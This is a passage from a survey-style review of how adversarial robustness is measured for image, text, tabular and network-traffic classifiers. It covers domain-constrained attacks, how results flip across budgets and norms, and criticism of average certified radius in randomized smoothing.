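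The gain could also have come from searching fewer dimensions, whatever their frequency. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They ran a gradient attack on ImageNet classifiers and restricted the perturbation to low, middle, high or randomly selected frequencies, with the same number in each group. Low frequencies gave the highest success rate in every comparison, so having fewer dimensions can't by itself explain the advantage.

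Whether restricting an attack to low frequencies made it more successful depended on the search and the network. Against an adversarially trained network with an L∞ budget of 16/255, the restriction helped when the attack took a single step. With ten steps, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, and the restriction no longer helped. It helped again in a harder test, where the attack had ten steps and a budget of 32/255 to make the network output one chosen label out of 1,000. Against an ordinary network, the unrestricted attack was more successful. Sharma and colleagues think that the defences they tested made networks less vulnerable to high-frequency changes but not to low-frequency ones, so an unrestricted attack on a defended network puts much of its effort into the high-frequency changes that the defence protects against.

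## What happens when attacks must obey the rules of text, tables and network traffic?

When an attack has to produce a meaningful sentence, a consistent record or a possible network flow, its measured success usually falls, in one case from 93% to 5%. Part of the drop reflects real protection, because the rules exclude some adversarial examples. The rest depends on how researchers enforce the rules, because an attack that ignores them while searching can miss valid adversarial examples that another attack would find.

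### What makes a change valid

Domain constraints are rules based on what the data represents rather than on a norm. They exclude inputs that could not occur or that no longer mean what the original meant.

In text, a replacement word has to keep the meaning of the sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows how TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, can break this rule. TextFooler changed a film reviewer's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but a human reader might well make the same change, so it isn't clear that the classifier made a mistake.

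In a loan record, the fields must agree with one another, like the loan amount and the monthly instalment in the earlier example.

In network data, the protocol limits the values that other fields can take. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, give the example of a flow (the record of one exchange between computers) that uses the protocol UDP and the file-transfer service TFTP. If an attacker changes the service to FTP, which needs TCP, they must also change the protocol field and set any field that applies only to other protocols to zero.

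### Discarding, repairing or searching

Researchers can run an ordinary attack and then discard or repair the invalid results, or they can build the rules into the search. These procedures can give very different success rates for the same model and rules.

Suppose an attack that ignores the rules produces one altered record for each of 100 correctly classified inputs. The predicted label changes on 80 of the records, but 60 of those 80 break a rule. Of the 20 records that keep their predicted label, 10 break a rule.

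| Procedure | Outcome | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | 80 labels change | 80% |
| Discard invalid records, divide by all inputs | 20 valid successes remain | 20/100 = 20% |
| Discard invalid records, divide by valid records | 20 successes among 30 valid records | 20/30 = 67% |
| Repair invalid records | 15 of the 60 become valid and keep the wrong label | 35/100 = 35% |
| Search among valid records only | the search finds 50 successes | 50/100 = 50% |

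The figures for repair and for the valid-only search are assumptions, but the order is typical. If 55 of the inputs have a valid adversarial example, the rates of 20%, 35% and 50% are lower bounds on the true 55%, because they count only valid successes and divide by all 100 inputs. The 80% is not a lower bound because it includes invalid records, and the 67% is not one because discarding invalid records also removed inputs from the denominator. Like clipping after the attack, repair may undo the change that fooled the model.

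Discarding examples also changes the average perturbation size, but only by removing some examples from the average, while repair changes the examples that are averaged. Either procedure can therefore raise or lower the average without any change in how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary.

### Stricter limits on word swaps

TextFooler ranks the words in a sentence by how much they matter to the prediction, then replaces them one by one until the label changes. It checks each swap with two similarity scores, one comparing the old word with the new one and the other comparing the whole sentence before and after. Both scores have a maximum of 1, and TextFooler accepted word pairs that scored 0.5 or more.

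Morris and colleagues asked paid raters whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". The team set 4 ("agree") as the standard and chose new limits to meet it:

1. Raters judged pairs of words, and the team used their answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9.
2. With that limit in place, the team ran the attack at five minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per setting.
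3. At 0.98, raters agreed on average that the meaning had survived, so the team chose that value.
4. A grammar checker rejected any swap that introduced an error.

The adjusted attack kept TextFooler's search but applied the limits at every step, so it searched only valid sentences. The target was BERT, a widely used language model, trained separately for each dataset. Raters did not judge the last two datasets, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

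| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | | |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | | |

Attack success fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, mostly because of the word limit. Removing only that limit brought success back to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the sentence limit brought it to between 23% and 45%, and removing only the grammar checker added less than two percentage points.

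The same study corrected an earlier comparison. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than the developers of GeneticAttack, which evolves a pool of candidate sentences. But GeneticAttack had required a word similarity of 0.75, so the difference might have come from the looser limit. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits on the Movie Review sentences:

| Limits | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries to the classifier |
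|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's original | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

GeneticAttack's search did better under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser enforcement. The lead under the stricter limits is small, at most 14 sentences in 1,000, and it took more than 160 times as many queries. (The two tables give different success rates for TextFooler's original setup on this dataset, 86.6% and 91.1%, and Morris and colleagues don't explain why.)

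Under the stricter limits, attacks succeeded less often and changed fewer words, about two instead of nearly four in sentences of about 20 words. The lower success rate makes the classifier look far more robust, but the smaller number of changed words makes it look less robust.

A stricter word limit alone should not reduce the number of swaps a given sentence needs, since it only removes options. The drop probably occurs because sentences that needed many swaps are no longer among the successes. The sentence limit would strengthen this selection effect, because each extra swap tends to lower the similarity of the whole sentence. This explanation is inferred from averages. Nobody measured the constrained distance, which is the smallest number of valid swaps for each sentence, and a search that swaps one word at a time gives only an upper bound on it.

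### When the judge of validity is wrong

These results depend on models that measure similarity and check grammar, and such models make mistakes. Under TextFooler's original limits, an attack changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which met the similarity limit even though it reversed the point of the sentence.

Stricter limits make such errors rarer but don't eliminate them. The new sentence limit uses a version of BERT trained to score similarity, whose scores had a correlation of 0.865 with human ratings on a standard test. Individual examples can also fall well below 4 when the average rating is 4, and on Yelp the average itself was slightly below the standard. The raters often disagreed as well, with an average of only 5.6 of the ten choosing the most common answer.

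Morris and colleagues report no new grammatical errors under the stricter limits, but they used the same checker to enforce the grammar rule and count the errors, so the count had to be zero. They note that the checker has trouble with the Movie Review sentences, which are all in lower case.

The success rate is too high if the judge accepts invalid sentences, but if it rejects valid ones, the rate is too low and the classifier looks more robust than it is. The 10.6% could therefore be wrong in either direction. The study gives better evidence about wrongly accepted sentences, because raters saw examples the attack had produced, not candidates it had rejected. The judge's errors may also be linked to the classifier's, since both are versions of BERT, though the study doesn't test this.

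Morris and colleagues find BERT fairly robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. They leave open how robust it would be to an attacker who can rephrase whole sentences.

### Two network studies that seem to disagree

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded in 2020 that domain constraints hardly hinder attacks. In 2021, much the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues). Both studies used NSL-KDD, a collection of network connections labelled as harmless or as one of four kinds of attack.

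In 2020, the team took its rules from the training data. A field could have a value under a given protocol if at least one training connection combined the two. The attack then worked one feature at a time:

1. Calculate how strongly each feature affects the score for "harmless" and the scores for the other labels.
2. Change the most influential feature in the more useful direction.
3. If the new value doesn't fit the current protocol, switch to a protocol that allows it.
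4. Set every field that the new protocol doesn't use to zero, and restrict later steps to the fields it does use.

This attack changed one neural network's label to "harmless" for 99% to 100% of the connections in each attack class, altering about four features on average. The success rate covers 3,884 malicious connections and excludes another 2,532 that the network labelled harmless even without an attack.

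Sheatsley and colleagues also tested attackers who can't control some features. They froze random sets of the 41 original features and attacked 317 connections. The attack success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled about 12 features, and was just under 50% with five.

The 2021 study used 11 of the NSL-KDD features and added a phishing dataset with ten features per website. Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules with Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every possible rule of a simple either-or form and deletes any rule that a real record breaks. They then ran projected gradient descent without enforcing the rules and tried to repair the invalid results.

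Up to 82% of the altered records broke a rule. Repairing them raised measured accuracy by up to 34%, and the team concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust.

Several design differences help explain the contrast, and the most important is probably the choice of attack. Projected gradient descent tends to change every feature at once, which breaks many relations between features. The 2021 paper also includes an attack that changes one feature at a time, like the one from 2020. After ten steps, at most 10% of this attack's examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and the team could repair nearly all of them. So even within the 2021 study, the rules were much less of an obstacle to an attack that changed few features.

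The team also counted a record as correctly classified if it stayed invalid after the repair step. On the phishing data, about 40% of the records from projected gradient descent could not be repaired, so this choice alone might account for the whole 34% rise in accuracy. The choice would be reasonable if a real system rejected all such records. But a failed repair shows only that one program could not fix one record, not that the website has no valid adversarial example. The repair also changed some records back to the correct label, which would have raised accuracy however failed repairs were counted.

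The 2021 attacker also had less freedom. The repair program could change at most 20% of the features, or about two. The team kept every feature within the range seen for the record's original class, so that a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server would still look like one. The 2020 attack could switch protocols and clear all the affected fields in one step, and it didn't have to stay within the original class's range. It often changed the service to internet chat and raised the number of files accessed, both of which were strongly associated with harmless traffic in the training data. The attacks might not all still work after those changes.

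Building the rules into the search does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. In preliminary experiments for the 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the rules at every step and found that the search was sometimes confined to small, isolated regions of valid inputs. The 2020 attack may have avoided this problem by changing linked fields together, which let it move between regions.

Neither study shows whether attack success and perturbation size change together when the rules are imposed. The 2020 paper reports both under the rules, but compares them with results on images rather than with an unrestricted attack on the same network connections. The 2021 paper plots accuracy against the number of attack steps, but doesn't report the size of the repaired perturbations. Neither study measured distance to the decision boundary.

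### A stronger attack under the same kind of rules

If the 2021 result came largely from the attack, a better attack should do well under the same kind of rules. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) report that their gradient attack, TabPGD, produced valid adversarial examples in up to 87.6% of cases under rules from Valiant's algorithm, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. They present this as evidence against the claim that such rules make attacks fail.

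TabPGD accounts for differences between the features in a table. A yes-or-no field can't take the value 0.5, for example, and a change of one unit means something different for an age than for an income. The full system, CaFA, learns rules from a dataset, runs TabPGD, and then uses a logic solver to repair any remaining violations while trying to keep the input misclassified. CaFA still relies on repair after the attack, but TabPGD leaves less to fix.

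CaFA expresses its rules as denial constraints, which list conditions that can't all hold at once. For instance, a phishing website's links can't all be empty if 20% of them lead to other sites. Valiant's algorithm deletes a rule as soon as one record breaks it, so a single faulty record can remove a correct rule. CaFA's method allows a rule to have a small share of exceptions.

As with text, the rules may accept impossible records or reject real ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues find that denial constraints balance these errors better than practical versions of Valiant's rules, which often accept records that no real website or network could produce. Some of the 87.6% may therefore not be realistic attacks. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned in 2021 rejected about 1.7% of the real connections in the NSL-KDD test set. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn altered phishing records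 back into working web pages, and succeeded more often with CaFA's examples than with those from earlier attacks.

CaFA measures an attacker's effort by the number of features changed and the size of the largest change, scaled to each feature's normal variation. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that it produces valid, successful examples at a higher rate than earlier attacks, and that it changes few features and by smaller amounts. Both results make the models look less robust. This is expected when the rules stay fixed and the search improves, because a better search can succeed on more inputs and find smaller changes. The effort is measured only on the examples CaFA found, so the measurements are upper bounds on the constrained distance.

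### Discarding invalid network flows

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tested seven standard attacks against a small neural network on NSL-KDD. They rounded yes-or-no fields to the nearest whole number, then discarded any flow whose protocol, service and flags were incompatible. This removed up to 80.3% of an attack's examples.

Grini and colleagues then tested examples made on that network against seven other classifiers, and reported a "severity" before and after discarding. They don't define the term, but they give it as a percentage and treat a higher value as greater vulnerability, so it is probably some kind of success rate. Bastani and colleagues' "adversarial severity" is a different measure, the mean distance of successes.

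Attack severity fell in 41 of the 42 combinations of classifier and attack. For a support vector machine under projected gradient descent, for example, it fell from 53.80% to 1.70%. The exception was an attack that changes only a few features, used against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow by the most similar flows in its training data. That attack's severity rose from 35.39% to 44.13%.

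If severity is the share of examples that fool the classifier, this rise probably occurs because discarding examples shrinks the denominator. Suppose 354 of 1,000 examples fool the classifier, and 400 remain after discarding, 177 of which fool it. The rate rises from 35% to 44%, although the number of successful examples has halved. Discarding examples can't add successes, so the higher percentage would not mean that the rules had made the classifier easier to attack.

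Grini and colleagues conclude that valid inputs often make attacks more damaging, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in attack success in 41 of 42 cases. They report no perturbation sizes or boundary distances, so we can't tell from their results how changes in success related to changes in distance.

### Why unconstrained tests mislead for tables

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests whether a model's results against an ordinary attack carry over to attacks that obey the rules of the data. It covers five datasets: loan applications, phishing addresses, malicious software, hospital patients and traffic from hijacked computers. For each dataset, it trains five kinds of neural network, with and without adversarial training and artificial extra data.

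The constrained adaptive attack combines two searches. The first follows the gradient of the loss, with a penalty for broken rules and a projection that corrects some of them. The second is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate records and keeps those that come closest to fooling the model with a small, valid change. This second search can handle rules that provide no usable gradient.

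For networks with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules had no relation to robustness to the constrained attack. Simonetto and colleagues found a linear relation between the two for three of the five kinds of network after adversarial training with extra data.

Ordinary accuracy was no better a predictor of robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under the constrained attack. The table gives results for standard training without extra data.

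| Network | Loans, accuracy | Loans, robust accuracy | Phishing, accuracy | Phishing, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 93.6% | 8.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 92.5% | 49.5% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 93.3% | 58.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 93.4% | 11.0% |

On the loan data, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the five networks is about three points before the attack and more than 50 points under it. By contrast, the malware classifiers all have a robust accuracy of at least 93%.

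The relation may be missing because each network relies on different features. A rule increases the distance to the boundary most when it blocks the changes to which a network is most sensitive, so the same rule might double the distances for one network and barely affect another. The benchmark can't confirm this explanation because it reports accuracy within an L2 budget, but not average perturbation sizes or boundary distances.

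Simonetto and colleagues also write that ignoring domain constraints overstates robustness. This can't be true for a perfect attacker, because constraints only remove options. It can be true in practice if the unconstrained attack searches badly, or if the researchers count its invalid examples as failures. The earlier loan study was an extreme case of the second problem, since none of the altered applications obeyed the rules.

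### Repairing boundary attacks after they finish

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest side-by-side figures for attack success and distance. The team tested CatBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, on 1,000 network flows. Each flow had two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state.

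They used the Boundary Attack, described earlier, and HopSkipJumpAttack, which also starts from an input with a wrong label and moves towards the original. In one version, the attacks treated every category column as an ordinary number. In the other, they repaired the results by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the largest value in each category. "Success" in the table is the share of labels that changed or, for attacks aiming for the label "harmless", the share of attacked flows that received that label.

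| Attack and goal | Success, no rules | Success, repaired | Distance, no rules | Distance, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any other label | 68.8% | 9.4% | 147.2 | 2.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, any other label | 81.8% | 42.9% | 147.2 | 4.0 |
| Boundary Attack, "harmless" | 100% | 12.2% | 145.6 | 2.0 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, "harmless" | 100% | 48.3% | 145.6 | 4.0 |

Success and median distance both fell in every row, so the two metrics again support opposite conclusions about robustness. But distance fell mainly because the repair step shortened the perturbations directly, and selection played little part. The distance adds the scaled change in the numerical features to the number of category columns that changed. Switching one category changes two columns, so a distance of 2.0 corresponds to one switch and 4.0 to two. Without rules, the attacks put values as high as 247,739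 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1, and the repair step replaced those values with a single valid category.

The figures measure the distance from the original flow to the altered one. The unrestricted figures can't be close to the distance to the decision boundary, because an attacker without rules could also use the repaired examples. At least some of the flows that looked 147 away therefore have an adversarial example about 2 or 4 away. The two attacks have the same median even though one succeeded more often. Silva and colleagues suggest that the medians converged because there were so many successes. Both attacks may instead have started from the same random points and hardly moved.

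The repaired results also understate what a valid attack can do. The team ran a third attack, A2PM, and specified in advance which features were categorical and how much the numerical ones could change. A2PM changed the label on 89.2% of the flows at a median distance of 2.05, while the repaired Boundary Attack succeeded on only 9.4% at nearly the same median distance. Most of the apparent protection against the Boundary Attack therefore came from repairing its output after the search rather than from the rules themselves.

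Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, which gives less weight to invalid or very distant examples. When they considered only the strongest attacks, the model scored 73 without the rules and 13 with them. It looks less robust against the more restricted attacker partly because the weighting cuts HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate without the rules from 81.8% to 0.12%. Also, only the constrained score includes A2PM. Without A2PM, the same formula gives a constrained score of about 55, so most of the gap between 73 and 13 comes from adding a better attack. Silva and colleagues warn against reading the unconstrained score as a measure of the model's robustness, and present it as an example of how an unsuitable test can make a model look safe.

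## Can changing the constraint set reverse which model looks more robust?

Changing the constraint set can reverse which of two models looks more robust. One model can be more robust than the other at a small perturbation budget but less robust at a larger one, and the ranking can also change with the norm. In Simonetto and colleagues' tabular benchmark, for instance, the robustness of ordinarily trained networks to attacks that ignored domain rules did not predict their robustness to attacks that followed them.

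Suppose models P and Q both label the same five inputs correctly. All five inputs are at distance 3 from P's decision boundary. For Q, two inputs are at distance 1 and three are at distance 9.

| Budget | Success rate, P | Success rate, Q | More robust by success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 40% | P |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | Q |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | equal |

The constraint sets are nested, so the attacker's success rate against either model can't fall as the budget grows. But nesting doesn't limit how fast each rate rises. When the budget increases from 2 to 4, the attacker goes from succeeding on none of the inputs to P to succeeding on all of them, while its success rate against Q stays the same.

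Ranking the models by the mean distance of successful attacks also gives an order that reverses as the budget grows, but at a different budget than for the success rate. At a budget of 4, the mean distance is 3 for P and 1 for Q, so it favours P while the success rate favours Q. At a budget of 10, it is 3 for P and 5.8 for Q, so it favours Q.

On a plot of attack success rate against budget, P's robustness curve jumps from 0% to 100% at a budget of 3, where it crosses Q's. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that two such curves can cross any number of times. Given any two finite lists of budgets that share no values, they construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second.

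A small version of their construction uses two classifiers and seven inputs on a line. The left classifier switches from label 0 to label 1 at −10, and the right classifier switches at 10. Four inputs with label 0 lie below −10, at distances 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5 from the left boundary. Three inputs with label 1 lie above 10, at distances 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 from the right boundary. Both classifiers are correct on all seven inputs, and each input is more than 20 away from the other classifier's boundary, so we can choose the distances to each boundary separately. At budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the attack succeeds on 0, 2, 2 and 4 inputs for the left classifier and on 1, 1, 3 and 3 for the right one, so which classifier looks more robust changes with each increase in budget.

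### Five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three budgets

The theorem shows only that reversals are possible, but Risse and colleagues also found them in published networks. They compared five small CIFAR-10 classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained differently. One used standard training, one used adversarial training, and one used KW, Wong and Kolter's provable defence. The other two used maximum margin regularization (MMR), which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. One of these combined MMR with adversarial training, and the other, MMR-UNIV, applied it in L1 and L∞ together.

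The table gives the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, under projected gradient descent in L∞. Lower is better.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. KW is third at 1/255 and first at both 4/255 and 8/255. All three budgets are within the normal range for CIFAR-10 papers, so a researcher could choose a conventional budget that favours either method.

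The reversal between KW and adversarial training is much firmer than the one between MMR-UNIV and adversarial training. KW's error is 5 percentage points higher than adversarial training's at 1/255, but 11 points lower at 4/255 and 19 points lower at 8/255. MMR-UNIV overtakes adversarial training at 8/255 by one percentage point, which rounding could exaggerate. The attack used to measure these errors can miss adversarial examples, so the true errors may be higher. To undo the KW reversal at 4/255, however, the share of images on which the attack misses an adversarial example would have to be at least 11 percentage points higher for the KW network than for the adversarially trained one.

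Some orders don't change at all. Standard training is worst at every budget, and MMR with adversarial training beats MMR-UNIV at all three.

A method can also be tuned to the budget used to test it. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MMR networks trained at an L∞ budget of 0.1 on two greyscale image sets, handwritten digits and clothing. Both curves change slope at about 0.1, and the researchers suggest that training may have moved the boundary just past the tested budget without making the networks much more robust beyond it. They also surveyed 22 papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results at only one budget.

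### When the norm changes

Model A uses one feature, so its boundary is perpendicular to that feature's axis, at an L2 distance of 1.0 from some input. Model B gives two features equal weight, so its boundary is diagonal to both, at an L2 distance of 1.2 from the same input. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives the distances in the other norms:

| Norm | Distance, model A | Distance, model B | More robust |
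|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.0 | 1.70 | B |
| L2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| L∞ | 1.0 | 0.85 | A |

As in the earlier example with frozen features, an L∞ attacker gains from changing every feature the model uses, while an L1 attacker needs to change only one. Changing each feature by 0.85 is therefore enough to fool B under L∞, but changing the second feature does not help against A.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, show that changing the norm stretches or compresses a linear classifier's whole robustness curve by a constant factor. This factor depends on the classifier's weights, so two classifiers' curves can stretch by different amounts, which can create or remove a crossing.

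For example, two inputs might lie at L2 distances of 1 and 3 from the axis-aligned model's decision boundary, and at 1.2 and 2 from the diagonal model's. In L2, the diagonal model is more robust at a budget of 1.1 but less robust at 2.5. In L∞, the diagonal model's distances shrink to 0.85 and 1.41 while the axis-aligned model's stay at 1 and 3, so the diagonal model is not more robust at any budget.

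When the boundary is curved, the norm can also change the shape of a single model's robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, all at an L2 distance of 1 from it, so the L2 curve jumps from 0% to 100% at that distance. The shortest routes to the parabola run in different directions, so the L1 and L∞ distances differ from point to point and those curves climb gradually.

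A perturbation's L∞ size is never larger than its L2 or L1 size, so a model that withstands every L∞ perturbation up to ε also withstands every L2 and L1 perturbation up to ε. This guarantee is weak in practice because the usual L2 and L1 budgets are much larger than the usual L∞ budget. Robustness at 8/255 in L∞ guarantees robustness in L2 only up to 0.031, about one-sixteenth of RobustBench's L2 budget.

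Risse and colleagues also found a reversal between norms in their CIFAR-10 networks. An MMR network trained for an L2 budget of 0.1 was more robust than MMR-UNIV at an L∞ budget of 2/255, but less robust at the L2 budget it was trained for. By contrast, the MMR network trained for L∞ had better robustness curves in both norms than the one trained for L2.

### If nobody knows the attacker's metric in advance

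A designer who knows the attacker's norm and budget can train the model for them. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* studies the case where the attacker picks the metric after training, and proves that in some problems no model of moderate size can then be robust.

The proof uses encryption, and a simplified version goes as follows:

1. Each input consists of three encrypted copies of its own label, each locked with a different key.
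2. The keys are very long, so a small model has room for only one. It decrypts that copy and reads off the label.
3. Each possible metric protects two of the copies and lets the attacker replace the remaining one.
4. If the designer knows the metric before training, the model stores the key to a protected copy and is always right.
5. If the attacker chooses the metric afterwards, they choose one that leaves the model's copy open, and replace that copy with an encryption of the wrong label. The model can't read the other two copies, so it has no way to notice.

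A model large enough to store all three keys can decrypt every copy and take a majority vote, which makes it robust under all three metrics. In the full theorem, each input has n encrypted parts, and a model of size ℓ is enough if the metric is known. A model of size nℓ is robust under every metric in the class, but an attacker can fool any efficient classifier whose model is smaller than nℓ/2. If inputs have thousands of parts, the model must be thousands of times larger when the metric is unknown.

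In the three-key case, three small models each have a different key. Under each metric, a different model fails on every input while the other two are perfectly robust, so no ranking of the three is correct for more than one metric.

The theorem uses an artificial problem and doesn't show how often this happens with photographs or network flows. It also depends on the attacker choosing last. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies an easier situation, in which the learning algorithm has no explicit description of the constraint set but has some form of access to it during training. Robustness guarantees are possible there for a general constraint set, and the algorithm doesn't have to be built around a particular norm.

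### The dispute over average certified radius

Researchers in randomized smoothing have for years ranked models by a single number, their robustness averaged over all budgets. The results show how an average can hide a reversal, since the order of the models can depend on the budget.

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs a network on each copy and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that the network gives this label to a noisy copy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, no perturbation of L2 size less than

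$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the certified radius, a proven lower bound on the boundary distance. The average certified radius (ACR) is its mean over all test inputs, with zero for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Unlike the mean distance of successes, it leaves no input out.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a useless classifier can have an ACR as large as we like. Their classifier always answers with the most common label. If there are K labels, it is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and on those every noisy copy gets the same answer. After N copies, a statistical test can then certify that p is at least α^{1/N}, where α is the accepted chance of error. So

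$$\text{ACR} \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big)$$

and the right side grows without limit as N increases. In a sense the large average is correct, because a classifier that never changes its answer has no decision boundary to reach.

The useless classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with N, the number of noisy copies per input. With ten labels and σ = 1, reaching an ACR of 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies, while researchers normally use 100,000. Raising the ACR by adding more noise takes far less computation. At 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the classifier's ACR is about 0.38σ, so σ = 3 would give it an ACR of 1.14, higher than that of any network in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results.

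The number of copies can also reverse an order. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has p = 0.9 on every input, using two equally common labels and σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, always the same label | ACR, p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, although it is wrong on half the inputs.

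These examples work because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. An input with p below one half adds nothing to the ACR, so raising its p from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the ACR unchanged.

To test whether this had affected research, Sun and colleagues examined networks from several well-known training methods. The newer methods left more CIFAR-10 images with p near 0 and more with p near 1 than plain training on noisy images did. They then built a method that deliberately concentrates on easy images. It discards hard images partway through training, shows the network images with a large radius more often, and searches for noise that makes the network misclassify images it nearly always gets right.

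The table compares three methods at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS had the highest ACR of the earlier methods. The last four columns give certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the column's radius.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% |
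| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% |

The method that ignores hard images has the highest average certified radius (ACR) but the lowest accuracy at radius 0. At σ = 1, it discarded 42% of the training images. Its ACR was 0.844, compared with 0.534 for plain noise, but its accuracy at radius 0 was 42.0%, compared with 51.5% for plain noise. On ImageNet, a version of the method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain in ACR over plain noise.

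The robustness curves cross again in the table, where plain noise is better up to a radius of 0.25 and worse from 0.5 onwards. The ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a model can lose accuracy at small radii and still raise its ACR if it improves enough at large ones.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* found a similar trade-off in a system that estimates people's ages.

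 In this 2026 paper, more smoothing noise raised the mean certified radius but made the age estimates less accurate.

Sun and colleagues want researchers to abandon ACR and propose two replacements. If the number of noisy copies and the error rate α are fixed, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. If those settings vary, they suggest publishing the distribution of p over the test inputs. One model then counts as better only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs have p above the threshold. This rule can't rank some pairs of models, including plain noise and the method that focuses on easy images.

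A reader can also use the distribution to work out results for other settings without running the network again. For example, to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 copies and α = 0.01, an input needs p of at least 0.81. For the easy-image network, 31.6% of inputs meet that threshold, so that is its expected certified accuracy.

Choosing the best σ for each radius weakens part of the case against the newer methods. With that choice, the published CIFAR-10 figures give the easy-image method the highest certified accuracy at every listed radius from 0.25 to 2.5. Plain noise is ahead only at radius 0, by 81.3% to 76.6%. The easy-image method loses at radius 0.25 in the table above because the table uses σ = 0.5, and σ = 0.25 works better at that radius. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. Their evidence is strongest against using ACR alone to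 decide which method is best, as seven of the 13 papers in their survey did.

### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

Reversals are still common among strong defences in recent comparisons. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget around RobustBench's standard values. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places under L∞. These counts show that ranks are unstable, but they don't measure the size of the differences in robustness, because a change of several places can reflect a small difference in accuracy if many models have similar scores.

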